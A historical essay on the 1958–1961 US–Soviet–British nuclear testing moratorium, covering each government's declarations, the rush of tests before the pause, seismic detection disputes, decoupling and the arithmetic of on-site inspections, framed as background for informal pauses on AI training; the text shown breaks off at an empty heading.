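# The 1958–1961 nuclear testing moratorium, its collapse, and its lessons for informal pauses on AI training

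## How did the pause begin, and what did each government promise?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held no nuclear weapons tests for almost three years, from the first days of November 1958 until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union fired a device in the atmosphere. This moratorium rested on public declarations, which each government issued in its own words, and not on a treaty. None of the three had a right to send inspectors to the others' territory, so each had to judge from outside whether its rivals had stopped. Throughout the pause they negotiated at Geneva over a test ban, which would have been a treaty, but they did not agree on one. A company or state that announces a pause in training the most capable AI models, with no treaty behind it, gives the same sort of assurance, and for 1958–1961 we can compare what the governments promised with what they did.

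### What a nuclear test is for

A nuclear test is a deliberate explosion of a nuclear device to learn something from it. *Battlefield of the Cold War* (Fehner and Gosling, 2006), the US Department of Energy's history of atmospheric testing in Nevada, gives four purposes for American tests: to find out whether new designs worked, to confirm that existing weapons did, to measure the effects of explosions on buildings, vehicles, animals and equipment, and to explore civilian uses such as digging harbours. By 1958 the United States was also running many safety tests, in which a crew set off a weapon's conventional explosive at a single point, as an accident might, to see whether it released any nuclear energy. A state can keep its existing weapons without most of these tests. It needs tests chiefly to trust new weapons, so a halt tends to constrain the side with untested designs most.

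The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. It is measured in tons, kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons). The Hiroshima bomb yielded 15 kilotons, and Bravo, the largest American test, yielded 15 megatons. Hamilton, which the United States fired in Nevada in the autumn of 1958, yielded 1.2 tons.

Most nuclear tests before 1958 took place in the open air and produced fallout, radioactive dust that winds could carry around the world. Fallout became an international dispute after 28 February 1954 (1 March local time), when the United States conducted the Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected, and fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of them died, and Burr and Montford have no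 doubt that radiation played a part (*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a 2003 collection of declassified documents with commentary). Within weeks, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American weapons programme, denied that tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies were raising questions about radioactive strontium in food. In October 1957 its Advisory Committee on Biology and Medicine conceded that one had to assume some harm, including a small increase in leukaemia deaths. Burr and Montford report that a 2001 government study tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

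Underground testing offered a way to avoid fallout. In September 1957 the Livermore laboratory, one of the two American weapons laboratories, fired a 1.7-kiloton device called Rainier in a tunnel some 900 feet beneath a Nevada mesa, and no radioactivity escaped. Moving tests underground would largely answer the health objection to testing but do nothing about the arms race, so anyone who wanted to slow the development of weapons had to ask for a halt to tests of every kind.

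Three states had nuclear weapons by 1958, and Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the three between 1953 and 1958. Fehner and Gosling cite a figure of forty-two tests in 1957, up from nineteen the year before. France was still preparing its first test.

Earlier proposals to stop testing had failed because the governments disagreed about what else an agreement should include. In May 1955 the Soviet government called for an end to tests, and in June 1957 it called for a suspension of two or three years. The Western governments wanted a halt only as part of a broader agreement. In *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*, Eisenhower (1957) offered up to two years without tests as part of a "first-step disarmament agreement". The Australian prime minister, Menzies, later recalled in *Statement by the Prime Minister* that the two years were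 meant to allow time to work out international inspection of the production of fissionable material. The London talks on these proposals broke up in September 1957 without a date for the next session.

### The Soviet halt of March 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, decreed a unilateral end to Soviet tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The Soviet Union had finished a long series of tests just nine days earlier. The Supreme Soviet addressed its appeal to the British Parliament and the US Congress. According to *Appeal by Russia* (1958), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, it based the appeal on the harm that fallout did to living people and their descendants. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to other heads of government.

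The Soviet halt was conditional. In *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*, Khrushchev (1958) told the Chinese premier that if the other nuclear states went on testing, the Soviet government would conclude that it was no longer bound. *End of Nuclear Tests*, from Papers Past, records that he gave the same warning to President Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. The decree also said that in that event the government would be "free to act" with regard to Soviet security. It had no expiry date and no provision for inspection. Khrushchev also told Zhou that agreement was urgent because only three countries then had nuclear weapons, and it would become harder to reach once others had them.

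The release clause took effect almost at once. The United States had already scheduled a large Pacific test series, Hardtack, and fired the first shot on 28 April. From that day the Soviet Union could have resumed testing under its own terms, but it did not do so until 30 September.

*Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles*, a note of 30 August 1958 from the State Department's intelligence bureau to the Secretary of State, described the Soviet halt as political use of a gap in testing that would have occurred anyway. On that reading, five months of restraint under provocation was less of a sacrifice than it looked. Moscow knew of the American summer series, and the Soviets usually tested in August and the autumn. Cumming expected new Soviet tests before the end of October, and they came. In 1957 the corresponding series had begun at the end of August, so if that year is a fair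 guide, the halt delayed Soviet testing by about a month. The promise was still not a fraud, because the Soviet government kept it for longer than its terms required, though at a time of year when keeping it meant little sacrifice.

The administration in Washington was divided over the halt. The AEC and the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing. In June 1957, Edward Teller, a founder of Livermore, and two colleagues had told Eisenhower that stopping would prevent the development of "clean" weapons with little fallout, and that the Soviet Union could cheat. The President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower had set up under James Killian after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, disagreed. In early April 1958 it concluded that a ban would "freeze the edge" the United States held in weapons technology, and Killian advised the president to stop after Hardtack. Eisenhower confided that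 Teller's side had never much impressed him. The AEC proposed a compromise of twenty atmospheric tests a year, none above 100 kilotons, with no limit on underground tests. According to Fehner and Gosling, even the Defense Department would not commit to this.

Eisenhower did not match the Soviet halt, but he took up the mention of international control in Khrushchev's letter and offered to begin work on its technical problems before any disarmament agreement. Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, and experts from East and West met at Geneva from July. On 21 August they reported that a network of monitoring stations could police a ban, though it would have some limits in detecting small underground explosions.

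### Eisenhower's offer of 22 August 1958

The offer came the next day. It contained two separate suspensions, and it is easy to run them together.

In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) proposed that the nuclear powers negotiate an agreement to suspend tests and build an international control system. If the others accepted this in principle, the United States would withhold its own tests for one year from the beginning of the negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". The American side of the moratorium rested on this promise, which required only that talks start and that the Soviet Union not test, with no inspectors or signed agreement.

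The other suspension would take effect under the future treaty. The United States would stop testing one year at a time, and each year would begin with a finding that the inspection system was in place and working and that the parties were making satisfactory progress on "major and substantial arms control measures". The interim pause did not require inspection. Eisenhower added that his negotiators would be ready by 31 October, and that a halt to tests was not in itself a disarmament measure.

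A draft of 19 August had the one-year suspension starting on 1 October. The published text started it when the talks opened instead, which gave the testers another month. In *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, sent to his department, the Secretary of State noted with approval that the draft's promise to withhold tests of weapons left room for explosions with civilian purposes. He expected no propaganda disadvantage, since the Soviet decree of 31 March was worded in substantially the same way. As Dulles read them, then, neither government's promise ruled out all nuclear explosions.

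The AEC and the weapons laboratories had fought the decision to the end. On 12 August John McCone, the new head of the AEC, took Teller and Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, to see Eisenhower. Teller told the president that Hardtack had improved weapons "by a factor two to five" and that another year or two of tests would bring similar progress. Eisenhower admitted that he favoured continued testing underground, but he thought world opinion left him little choice. When McCone sent his predecessor, Lewis Strauss, to try again, Eisenhower replied that the Commission's alternatives led only to an indefinite arms race.

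Britain made a similar offer on the same day. It had resisted a ban while its hydrogen bomb was unfinished, but on 30 June the US Congress made a ban much easier for Britain to accept by allowing the transfer of weapons parts and nuclear material to allies with advanced nuclear weapons programmes.

Khrushchev answered in the newspaper *Pravda* on 30 August, and Arkadev (1958) had the answer circulated at the United Nations through *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Khrushchev agreed to begin talks on 31 October, proposed holding them in Geneva, and suggested that two or three weeks should be enough. But he wanted a permanent end to tests, and he called a one-year suspension meaningless because a year was "precisely the time required" to prepare another series. He also declared that the Western tests of that summer, more than thirty American explosions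 by his count, had released the Soviet Union from its March obligation. He did not commit to joining a one-year pause once the talks began, as Cumming noticed the same day.

The argument about the year was partly propaganda, but the American record supports it surprisingly well. Planning for Hardtack was well along by the spring of 1957, and the first shot came a year later. Fehner and Gosling write that when the pause began, the data from the 1958 series were enough to occupy American weapon scientists for at least a year or two. One participant remembered the whole testing organisation as "tired, tired, tired". A single year without tests, after a record number of them, set the American laboratories back rather little, and much the same was true of the Soviet halt in the spring.

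### The rush to test, September and October 1958

All three governments conducted nuclear tests in the ten weeks between the offer and the day it would take effect. Khrushchev pointed out that the British had begun a new series on 22 August, the day of the offer. In late August and early September, the US Defense Department secretly launched three small nuclear devices on missiles from the south Atlantic to an altitude of about 300 miles, to study the effect on the earth's magnetic field.

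The AEC had planned a modest autumn programme in Nevada. On 28 August McCone asked Eisenhower to approve nine shots and seven safety tests. He returned five times to request changes, and Eisenhower approved the last of them on 29 October. Between 12 September and 30 October the crews fired nineteen full-scale devices and eighteen safety tests, including four on each of two days. When emplacements ran short, they put safety devices in small buildings and heaped earth on top. Eleven of the full-scale shots yielded less than a kiloton. The largest, Blanca, yielded 22 kilotons and burst through the side of the mesa above it. A last device, Adam, hung from a balloon throughout 31 October while the mayor of Los Angeles protested about fallout and the weather threatened to carry a damaging shock wave to Las Vegas. The testers cancelled the shot at midnight.

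The Soviet series was shorter and far more powerful. From 30 September to 25 October, Soviet crews fired nineteen devices over Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic range. Several exceeded a megaton, and the largest reached 2.9 megatons. Many of the devices were warheads for new missiles. The United States conducted seventy-seven tests that year, a record.

A pause with a known starting date encourages a rush of tests beforehand. Each government had reason to gather as much new data as it could before the pause began, and none had promised not to test in the meantime. The rush also left the Soviet government with a grievance, because it had kept a running count of the tests.

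Sobolev (1958), in *Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*, passed the Soviet position to the United Nations on the day the talks opened. The Soviet government flatly rejected the one-year suspension. It complained that the United States alone had fired some fifty bombs since 31 March, and it claimed a right to match each Western explosion since that date with one of its own. It would give up this right at once if the West signed a permanent ban. It also asserted that no nuclear explosion anywhere went undetected. Its count of American tests casts some doubt on that claim, because the series that Fehner and Gosling describe add up to seventy-five American explosions between the end of April and the end of October. However, the Soviet drafters may have counted only those that Washington had announced, or used a round number.

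The Soviet position was more flexible in private. On 27 October the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Chinese ambassador that Moscow had a second proposal in reserve, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Cable from the Chinese Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1958). If necessary, the Soviet Union would agree to stop testing for five years, provided it could first match the number of Western tests since March. The demand for equal numbers appears in both proposals, so it was evidently more than a debating point, but the demand for a permanent ban was negotiable.

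When the Conference on the Discontinuance of Nuclear Weapons Tests opened at Geneva on 31 October, the two sides disagreed about its purpose. The United States had proposed to discuss a suspension that would continue under conditions, while the Soviet Union wanted testing to end "once and for all". Khrushchev had proposed that the talks take two or three weeks, but they lasted more than three years.

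### The first judgment of another party's conduct

The Soviet Union tested again on 1 and 3 November. It launched both devices, each of about ten kilotons, on rockets from a missile range near the lower Volga, far from the Arctic site of its autumn series. By then the American and British suspensions were in force, the talks had begun, and the UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution urging the negotiating parties not to test during the talks.

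The AEC announced that Soviet testing was continuing, and the president responded on 7 November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) quoted the condition he had set on 22 August and concluded that the Soviet action "relieves the United States from any obligation under its offer". He said the United States would still continue its suspension "for the time being". He understood that Britain would do the same, and he hoped that the Soviet Union would follow. If the Soviet Union did not "shortly" renounce testing as well, the United States would have to reconsider.

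The Soviet Union stopped testing without having promised to. In its last published position, it had claimed a right to dozens more explosions, and it made no formal pledge until August 1959. When the pause began, the Soviet government had therefore not declared how long it would last or what would end it.

Whether the November tests broke a promise depends on which government's text one reads. Under the American text, the Soviet Union had failed to meet the condition of the offer. Under the Soviet text, Moscow was exercising a right it had announced a few days before, and no Soviet promise forbade the tests. Fehner and Gosling take the simpler view that the Soviet testers were in a "mad rush" to finish their own series and narrowly missed the deadline. The Soviets stopped after two tests, though by their government's own count they had many left, which fits this view better than it fits the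 claim to equal numbers. But the American warning of 7 November or the General Assembly's vote may also have had some effect.

The American offer of August was conditional on the Soviet Union not resuming tests, and the Soviet Union was not testing at the time. On a strict reading, it resumed on 30 September, a month before the one-year American suspension was due to begin, and the offer could have lapsed then. Eisenhower mentioned the Soviet Arctic series in his statement but counted only what happened after 31 October. This was reasonable enough, since American crews were testing in Nevada during the same weeks, but it was a choice, and only the United States government had the standing to make it. That government had written the condition, and it also decided when the condition had failed and what should follow.

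On 7 November the American pause changed from a one-year promise with one condition to a policy that Washington had expressly said it could drop without breaking its word. In practice, everyone still treated 31 October 1959 as the date the American suspension would end.

### The declarations of 1959 and January 1960

As that date approached, the talks had produced no treaty. In late August 1959 the negotiators announced a six-week recess, and Eisenhower extended the suspension from 31 October to the end of the year, as Stars and Stripes' *Extends test ban until end of year* (1959) reported. The State Department did not say whether it expected an agreement or intended to resume tests afterwards. According to Time magazine, Eisenhower extended the suspension because the Geneva talks had stopped until 12 October so that he and Khrushchev could meet first, which would leave too little time before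 the suspension ran out. He overruled the Defense Department and the AEC, which objected mainly because the pause was delaying work on compact weapons with reduced fallout.

The other two governments made declarations within days. By the usual account, Britain said it would not resume tests while useful discussions continued at Geneva. This commitment had no end date, and it left the British government to decide when the discussions were no longer useful.

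The Soviet government made its pledge on 28 August, and The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959) printed the wording from the Soviet news agency Tass. The government had resolved "not to resume nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union" if the Western powers did not resume their tests. It would be free of the pledge "only in the case of resumption" by them. The published passage set no time limit and required no warning before a Soviet test.

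This was the firmest commitment any of the three had given. The March 1958 decree had depended on others stopping their tests, which they had not yet done. The new pledge described a halt already in place and could lapse in only one way. But the phrase "Western Powers" was ambiguous. The Soviet statement went on to speak of an agreement with the American and British governments, so the pledge could be read as referring to those two, but it did not name them. France, a Western power outside the moratorium, tested its first weapon in February 1960, and the effect of that test on the pledge became part of the dispute of 1961.

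On 12 November 1959 the Secretary of State, Christian Herter, said he favoured another brief extension while the talks went on, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Ban on Tests*. On 29 December, after American and Soviet experts had argued bitterly at Geneva over the detection of underground explosions, Eisenhower (1959) instead announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the moratorium would expire on 31 December. The United States considered itself free to resume testing, he wrote, but "we shall not resume nuclear weapons tests without announcing our intention in advance".

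The statement set no length of notice, so an announcement the day before a test would have satisfied it. Eisenhower also did not make resumption depend on any particular event, such as a Soviet test or a breakdown at Geneva. In the closing sentence, he promised that weapon research and "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue during "the period of voluntary suspension", although he had just declared the suspension at an end. The United States held no weapons tests in 1960 or for most of 1961, even though the declaration did not forbid them.

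In January 1960, again by the usual account, Khrushchev repeated to the Supreme Soviet that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. From then on, the pause consisted of three different promises. The United States could test with a day's warning without breaking its promise, but doing so would have released the Soviet Union from its own. No Soviet text required Moscow to give warning, but testing before the Western powers did would have broken its pledge. Britain had made its promise depend on the state of the negotiations. The table below compares the declarations, with "none" where a government stated no expiry or notice.

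| Government | Date | Declaration | Condition | Expiry | Duty of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 31 March 1958 | Ends its tests unilaterally | Free to act if other nuclear powers go on testing | None | None |
| Soviet Union | 30 August 1958 | Considers itself released; accepts talks from 31 October | Talks to aim at a permanent ban | None | None |
| Soviet Union | 31 October 1958 (date of UN letter) | Rejects a one-year halt; claims one test for each Western test since 31 March | Will stop at once if the West signs a permanent ban | When the numbers are equal | None |
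| Soviet Union | 28 August 1959 | Will not resume tests | Free only if the Western powers resume | None | None |
| Soviet Union | January 1960 | Repeats the pledge of August 1959 | As before | None | None |
| United States | 22 August 1958 | Will withhold tests for one year from the start of talks | Others accept talks in principle; no resumption by the Soviet Union | 31 October 1959 | None |
| United States | 7 November 1958 | Released from its offer, but continues the suspension "for the time being" | Will reconsider unless the Soviet Union "shortly" renounces tests | None | None |
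| United States | Late August 1959 | Extends the suspension | None reported | 31 December 1959 | None reported |
| United States | 29 December 1959 | Free to resume from the new year | None | Moratorium expires 31 December 1959 | Will announce any resumption in advance, with no period stated |
| Britain | 22 August 1958 | Offers a one-year suspension in parallel with the United States | Broadly the American terms, as the Soviet replies describe them | One year | None reported |
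| Britain | Late August 1959 | Will not resume tests | While useful discussions continue at Geneva | None | None reported |

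## Could a secret test have been detected?

During the pause, each government relied on its own monitoring from outside the others' borders, known as national technical means. American instruments would probably have detected a Soviet test of five kilotons or more in the atmosphere. They would probably also have registered an underground test of five to ten kilotons, but nobody at the time could have distinguished its signals from those of an earthquake. Negotiators at Geneva argued over this problem for most of three years and never agreed on how many inspections to allow.

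### Four ways to notice an explosion

A nuclear explosion in the air produces a pressure wave, a radio pulse and a cloud of radioactive debris, and an explosion in or near the ground also sends waves through the earth. The scientists who met at Geneva in the summer of 1958 studied a detection method for each of these effects, and the US Air Force was already using all four methods. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) notified the National Security Council of a report by a working group under the physicist Hans Bethe. An appendix to that report describes the American stations around the Soviet Union.

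Each acoustic station recorded the pressure wave from an explosion with four microphones at the corners of a square six to ten miles across. The wave reached the microphones at slightly different times, and the crew could use those differences to work out its direction. Several stations together could locate the explosion to within about 100 miles.

The electromagnetic stations recorded the radio pulse, which gives the time of an explosion to within a small fraction of a second. Lightning produces very similar pulses, and the stations picked up millions of them, so analysts usually searched the film only after they had an approximate time from another method.

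Air sampling is slower, but radioactive debris proves that an explosion was nuclear, and chemists could reconstruct much of the weapon's design from a good sample. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the Geneva experts expected ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart to detect the fallout from a one-kiloton explosion in the air five to twenty days later, with considerable error in locating the explosion. An aircraft that flew to roughly the right area could collect a sample after two to five days.

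Under good conditions, the seismic stations could detect ground movements of one or two millionths of a millimetre. They could locate an explosion to within two to five miles but gave only a rough estimate of its yield.

If an underground explosion is deep enough, its debris stays in the rock and only the seismic method can detect it. But earthquakes make seismic waves too. Roughly ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce signals about as strong as those of Rainier, the American tunnel test of 1957, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of these early technical disputes. A monitoring network therefore has to detect an event by picking its signal out of the background noise, and then identify it as an earthquake or an explosion.

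In 1958 the experts accepted only one way of identifying an earthquake. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, so the fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, should first lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake the rock slips, and at some stations the ground first drops. So if the ground clearly drops first at even one station, the event was an earthquake. But if every station that detected the event clearly recorded the ground rising first, it could have been either an explosion or an earthquake whose downward movements were too faint to read. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy*, the report of a panel that reviewed the whole subject for President Kennedy's disarmament adviser in March 1961, stated that seismic stations could identify some earthquakes, but that there was no known way to identify an underground nuclear explosion from its seismic signals alone. Settling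 a doubtful case required an on-site inspection.

### What the Conference of Experts concluded

The Conference of Experts ran from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The Soviet Union included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, in its delegation and regarded the technical work as a formality on the way to a treaty. The United States sent scientists, with three junior State Department observers, to find out whether anyone could police a treaty.

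The delegations agreed quickly about the atmosphere and the oceans, then bargained over the seismic network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to suit acoustic detection, and wanted to rely on existing earthquake observatories to detect underground tests. Western scientists objected that anyone could reverse the recorded first motion at an observatory by switching a few wires, so they refused to depend on stations run by the suspected state. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that a network would need about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, and the conference adopted a plan close to his.

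According to Burr and Montford's summary, 170 posts would detect any atmospheric test of a kiloton or more and 90 percent of underground tests of at least five kilotons. Richards and Zavales are more exact about the underground figure, writing that Penney expected his system to detect and identify 90 percent of earthquakes, rather than tests, equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to deal with the other 10 percent. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the experts' estimate that this remainder would be between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year in continental areas. Soviet scientists favoured the low end of the range and American scientists the high end.

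Rainier was the only underground nuclear explosion behind these figures. The Soviet scientists thought they could fill the gap with data from TNT explosions, but the Americans replied that the Rainier records were too inconsistent to extrapolate from. It was also unclear how far away Rainier had been detected. The AEC first announced that no instrument more than 250 miles away had detected the shot, then, after scientists protested, raised the distance to about 2,300 miles because of a recording from Alaska. Richards and Zavales inspected the Alaskan record and found numerous signals of similar size within the same 24 hours, so it is far from certain that the one in question came from Rainier. In December 1959, Secretary of State Christian Herter told senior officials that the experts had had to judge the system's underground capability largely from one shot, according to the State Department's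 *Memorandum of Meeting*.

### The Hardtack II data

The American autumn series of 1958, Hardtack II, added a little evidence. The *Summary Report of Strong-Motion Measurements, Underground Nuclear Detonations* gives yields for six of the underground shots, four of them below 0.2 kilotons. Only Logan and Blanca produced seismic records good enough to judge the Geneva system by. Logan's yield was five kilotons, and the seismologists took Blanca's to be 19, though Fehner and Gosling give 22.

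Air Force seismologists later lowered their estimate of the Rainier test's magnitude, a logarithmic measure of seismic signal strength, from 4.25 to 4.06, because the stations that had recorded it best appeared to have given unusually large readings. Even this small reduction meant that many more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of a given yield, since weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The seismologists also found that a signal's first motion had to be three times as strong as the background noise to be readable, rather than twice as strong, as they had assumed.

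On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the number of earthquakes equivalent to a given yield might be ten to fifteen times higher than the experts had thought. He said the network could identify 90 percent of events only from about 20 kilotons upwards, and would need many more posts to restore the five-kiloton limit. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, soon told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China alone would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

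The Soviet delegation refused to discuss the data. It called the announcement a diversion and insisted that the experts' report was the only technical basis for the talks. On 12 January, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Eisenhower that the reversal would look to the Soviets like "a breach of faith" and that the United States was in a "bad spot".

Meanwhile James Killian, the president's science adviser, asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to improve the network without adding manned posts. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* contains the panel's first findings, from January 1959. If each post had 100 seismometers instead of ten, the signal would stand out from the noise 1.5 to 2.5 times more clearly. By using slow waves along the earth's surface, which the Geneva plan had left out, analysts could identify at least a quarter of the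 earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. The panel's most ambitious idea was to fill the gaps in earthquake zones with unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart, about 35 for each manned post. In its final report in March, the panel estimated that such stations could identify 98 percent of one-kiloton events. It also warned that every estimate depended on Rainier and Hardtack II and had "all the limitations of that small sample".

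### Why historians call the new estimate mistaken

Burr and Montford, editors of the National Security Archive's documents on the test ban, say the pessimism of 1959 about detection was mistaken. The Air Force office that monitored foreign tests had used an estimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes that was "too high by a significant factor". Soviet scientists challenged the figure at the time, and some of the Air Force's own scientists had doubts. But the work was so classified that few people could check it, and officials learned of the error only in 1962.

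Richards and Zavales find three errors in Romney's estimates, all of which made a test ban look harder to police. Romney assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year worldwide of magnitude 4 or more, but seismologists now count about 7,500. He expected a dense network to detect events reliably down to magnitude 4 or 4.5; the modern figure is 3 to 3.5. He also underestimated the signal from larger explosions, so he matched them with weaker, more common earthquakes.

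The table below gives successive estimates of the number of earthquakes per year that a network would fail to distinguish from an explosion of about five kilotons. The estimates are based on different networks and cover different areas, so only the large changes between them are meaningful.

| Date | Estimate by | Area | Unidentified events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1958 | Bethe's working group | Soviet Union and China | 35 |
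| August 1958 | Conference of Experts | Continental areas | 20 to 100 |
| Early 1959 | Romney | Soviet Union and China | 100 to 500 |
| March 1961 | Fisk panel | Soviet Union, full network | 130 to 180 |
| Early 1970s | Richards and Zavales, looking back | Soviet Union and China | About zero |

Seismologists reached the figure in the last row partly by correcting the 1959 numbers and partly through better instruments and methods, most of which they developed after 1960 with money that the Berkner panel had recommended. An official in 1959 could have known that the number was very uncertain, because the Berkner panel said so, and that Soviet scientists disputed it, but not that it would fall to nothing. The experts' first estimate, based on a single shot, turned out to be closer to the truth than the revision, which used three. The additional data did not help because the largest error was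 in the earthquake count, and no test in Nevada could have exposed it.

### Decoupling

While the delegations were arguing over Hardtack II, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, suggested that a country could disguise an underground test by setting it off in a very large cavity. The strength of a seismic signal depends on how much of the explosion's energy passes into the surrounding rock. An explosion in a tight chamber crushes the rock and sends out a strong wave, but in a very large cavity the pressure on the walls is low enough that the rock springs back without lasting damage, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, enough to make a 300-kiloton explosion look like one kiloton.

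Edward Teller had claimed since the previous summer that testers could muffle an underground shot, and Carson Mark, a Los Alamos physicist, had disagreed. Now even Bethe, who favoured a ban, accepted the theory. Scientists still disagreed about its practical value, and the Berkner panel thought a tenfold reduction in the seismic signal more likely. In July 1959 another panel, led by the physicist Robert Bacher, calculated that a ten-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. Bacher doubted that anyone could easily build one, but he reported that the idea had "stood up against severe theoretical scrutiny". In March 1960 American scientists confirmed the effect by setting off chemical explosions in cavities, though the reduction was less than 300-fold.

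Decoupling made a strong impression on Eisenhower, who concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". Killian's successor, George Kistiakowsky, had told him in July 1959 that a 100-kiloton weapon, decoupled by a factor of 200, would produce the same signal as a half-kiloton blast. By the count then in use, which was too high, about 1,715 Soviet earthquakes a year were at least that strong. In December Kistiakowsky instead stressed the difficulty of decoupling. He told the officials at Herter's meeting that the big hole it required would cost $20 million to $50 million, and that the question was whether the Soviets would really go to such trouble. He added that a state could in theory test behind the moon.

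Kistiakowsky was right to ask about cost and motive, because physics alone could not settle the matter. If decoupling worked at all, no feasible monitoring network could rule out every secret test. That did not mean a secret test was likely, or worth its cost and the risk of exposure.

The Soviet government agreed in November 1959 to let scientists discuss the new evidence in a second technical working group. The first group, on tests at high altitude and in space, had agreed on much of its report, but the second group's meetings went badly. Soviet scientists again complained that the Hardtack instruments differed from those in the Geneva plan, a weak objection because the Hardtack instruments had done better in a comparison. They also had a good objection, which concerned the "shadow zone" between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, where a layer deep in the earth scatters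 the waves and stations record weak signals or none. The Americans had included readings from this zone in their averages, which lowered the magnitudes of Logan and Blanca and so increased the number of earthquakes that resembled them. The Soviet side wanted to exclude these readings. It also pointed out that fewer than thirty of the stations had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude.

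Bethe and Latter then presented decoupling. Bethe recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, because the theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. After several meetings, the Russians admitted that decoupling was valid in theory but said no one had shown that it worked. The group could not agree on a common text, so each delegation attached its own account to the report. Harold Brown, by then scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote afterwards that his Soviet colleagues had accepted the decoupling claims in private and denied them in the public sessions. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* summarizes his telegram in one line, as saying that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing. Brown was right that detection could not be foolproof, but it did not follow that the United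 States should test. Herter had said months earlier that Washington would have to accept an "imperfect" system if the Soviets gave up their veto on inspections.

### How many inspections would have been enough?

The Fisk panel estimated that, once the full Geneva network was running, 30 to 60 Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified. Scientists then equated that magnitude with an explosion of about 20 kilotons. The panel did not use its counts to calculate the probability of catching a violator, but a rough estimate is possible and helps explain the dispute over inspections.

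Take the upper figure, 60, and suppose that the Soviet Union also holds one secret underground test that year, strong enough for the network to locate. Inspectors now have 61 suspicious events and no way of telling from the seismic records which is the test. If they choose *n* of the 61 at random, they visit the right site with probability *n*/61. A visit to the right site may still find nothing, so let *s* be the probability that it produces proof. The chance of catching the test is then

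*P* = *s* × *n* / 61.

If inspection always works (*s* = 1), the inspectors need 31 visits for an even chance and 55 for a 90 percent chance. The chance is 33 percent with the twenty visits a year that the United States eventually proposed, and 5 percent with the three that the Soviet Union eventually offered. The table shows the same calculation for two of the panel's other counts.

| Case | Unidentified earthquakes a year | Visits for a 50% chance | Visits for a 90% chance | Chance with 20 visits | Chance with 3 visits |
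|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 kilotons and above, posts moved into earthquake zones | 18 | 10 | 18 | 100% | 16% |
| About 20 kilotons and above, posts as planned | 60 | 31 | 55 | 33% | 5% |
| About 5 kilotons and above, posts as planned | 180 | 91 | 163 | 11% | 2% |

These figures assume that a team visiting the right site would always find the test, which is too optimistic. The network could narrow the search only to an area of 200 to 500 square kilometres, and Fisk and his colleagues declined to give a figure for a team's chance of finding a well-hidden test there. If a team succeeded half the time, twenty visits would give a 16 percent chance of finding the test, and visits to all 61 sites would give 50 percent. Inspections would not have helped with a test so small or so well decoupled that the network never located it.

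In other respects the figures understate the chance of catching a test. Inspectors would not choose at random if spies or intercepted messages pointed to a particular site, and the panel thought that a team with such a lead would search much harder. A state developing a new weapon might also need more than one test. If it held five in the year, twenty perfect visits would have about an 85 percent chance of catching at least one, and three would have about a 22 percent chance.

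The number of earthquakes mattered at least as much as the quota of visits. The panel thought its numbers could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so twenty visits might have had anywhere from a 17 to a 65 percent chance of catching a single test. Moving the planned posts into the earthquake zones would have improved detection more than any concession on numbers that either side was discussing.

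### Inspection at the negotiating table

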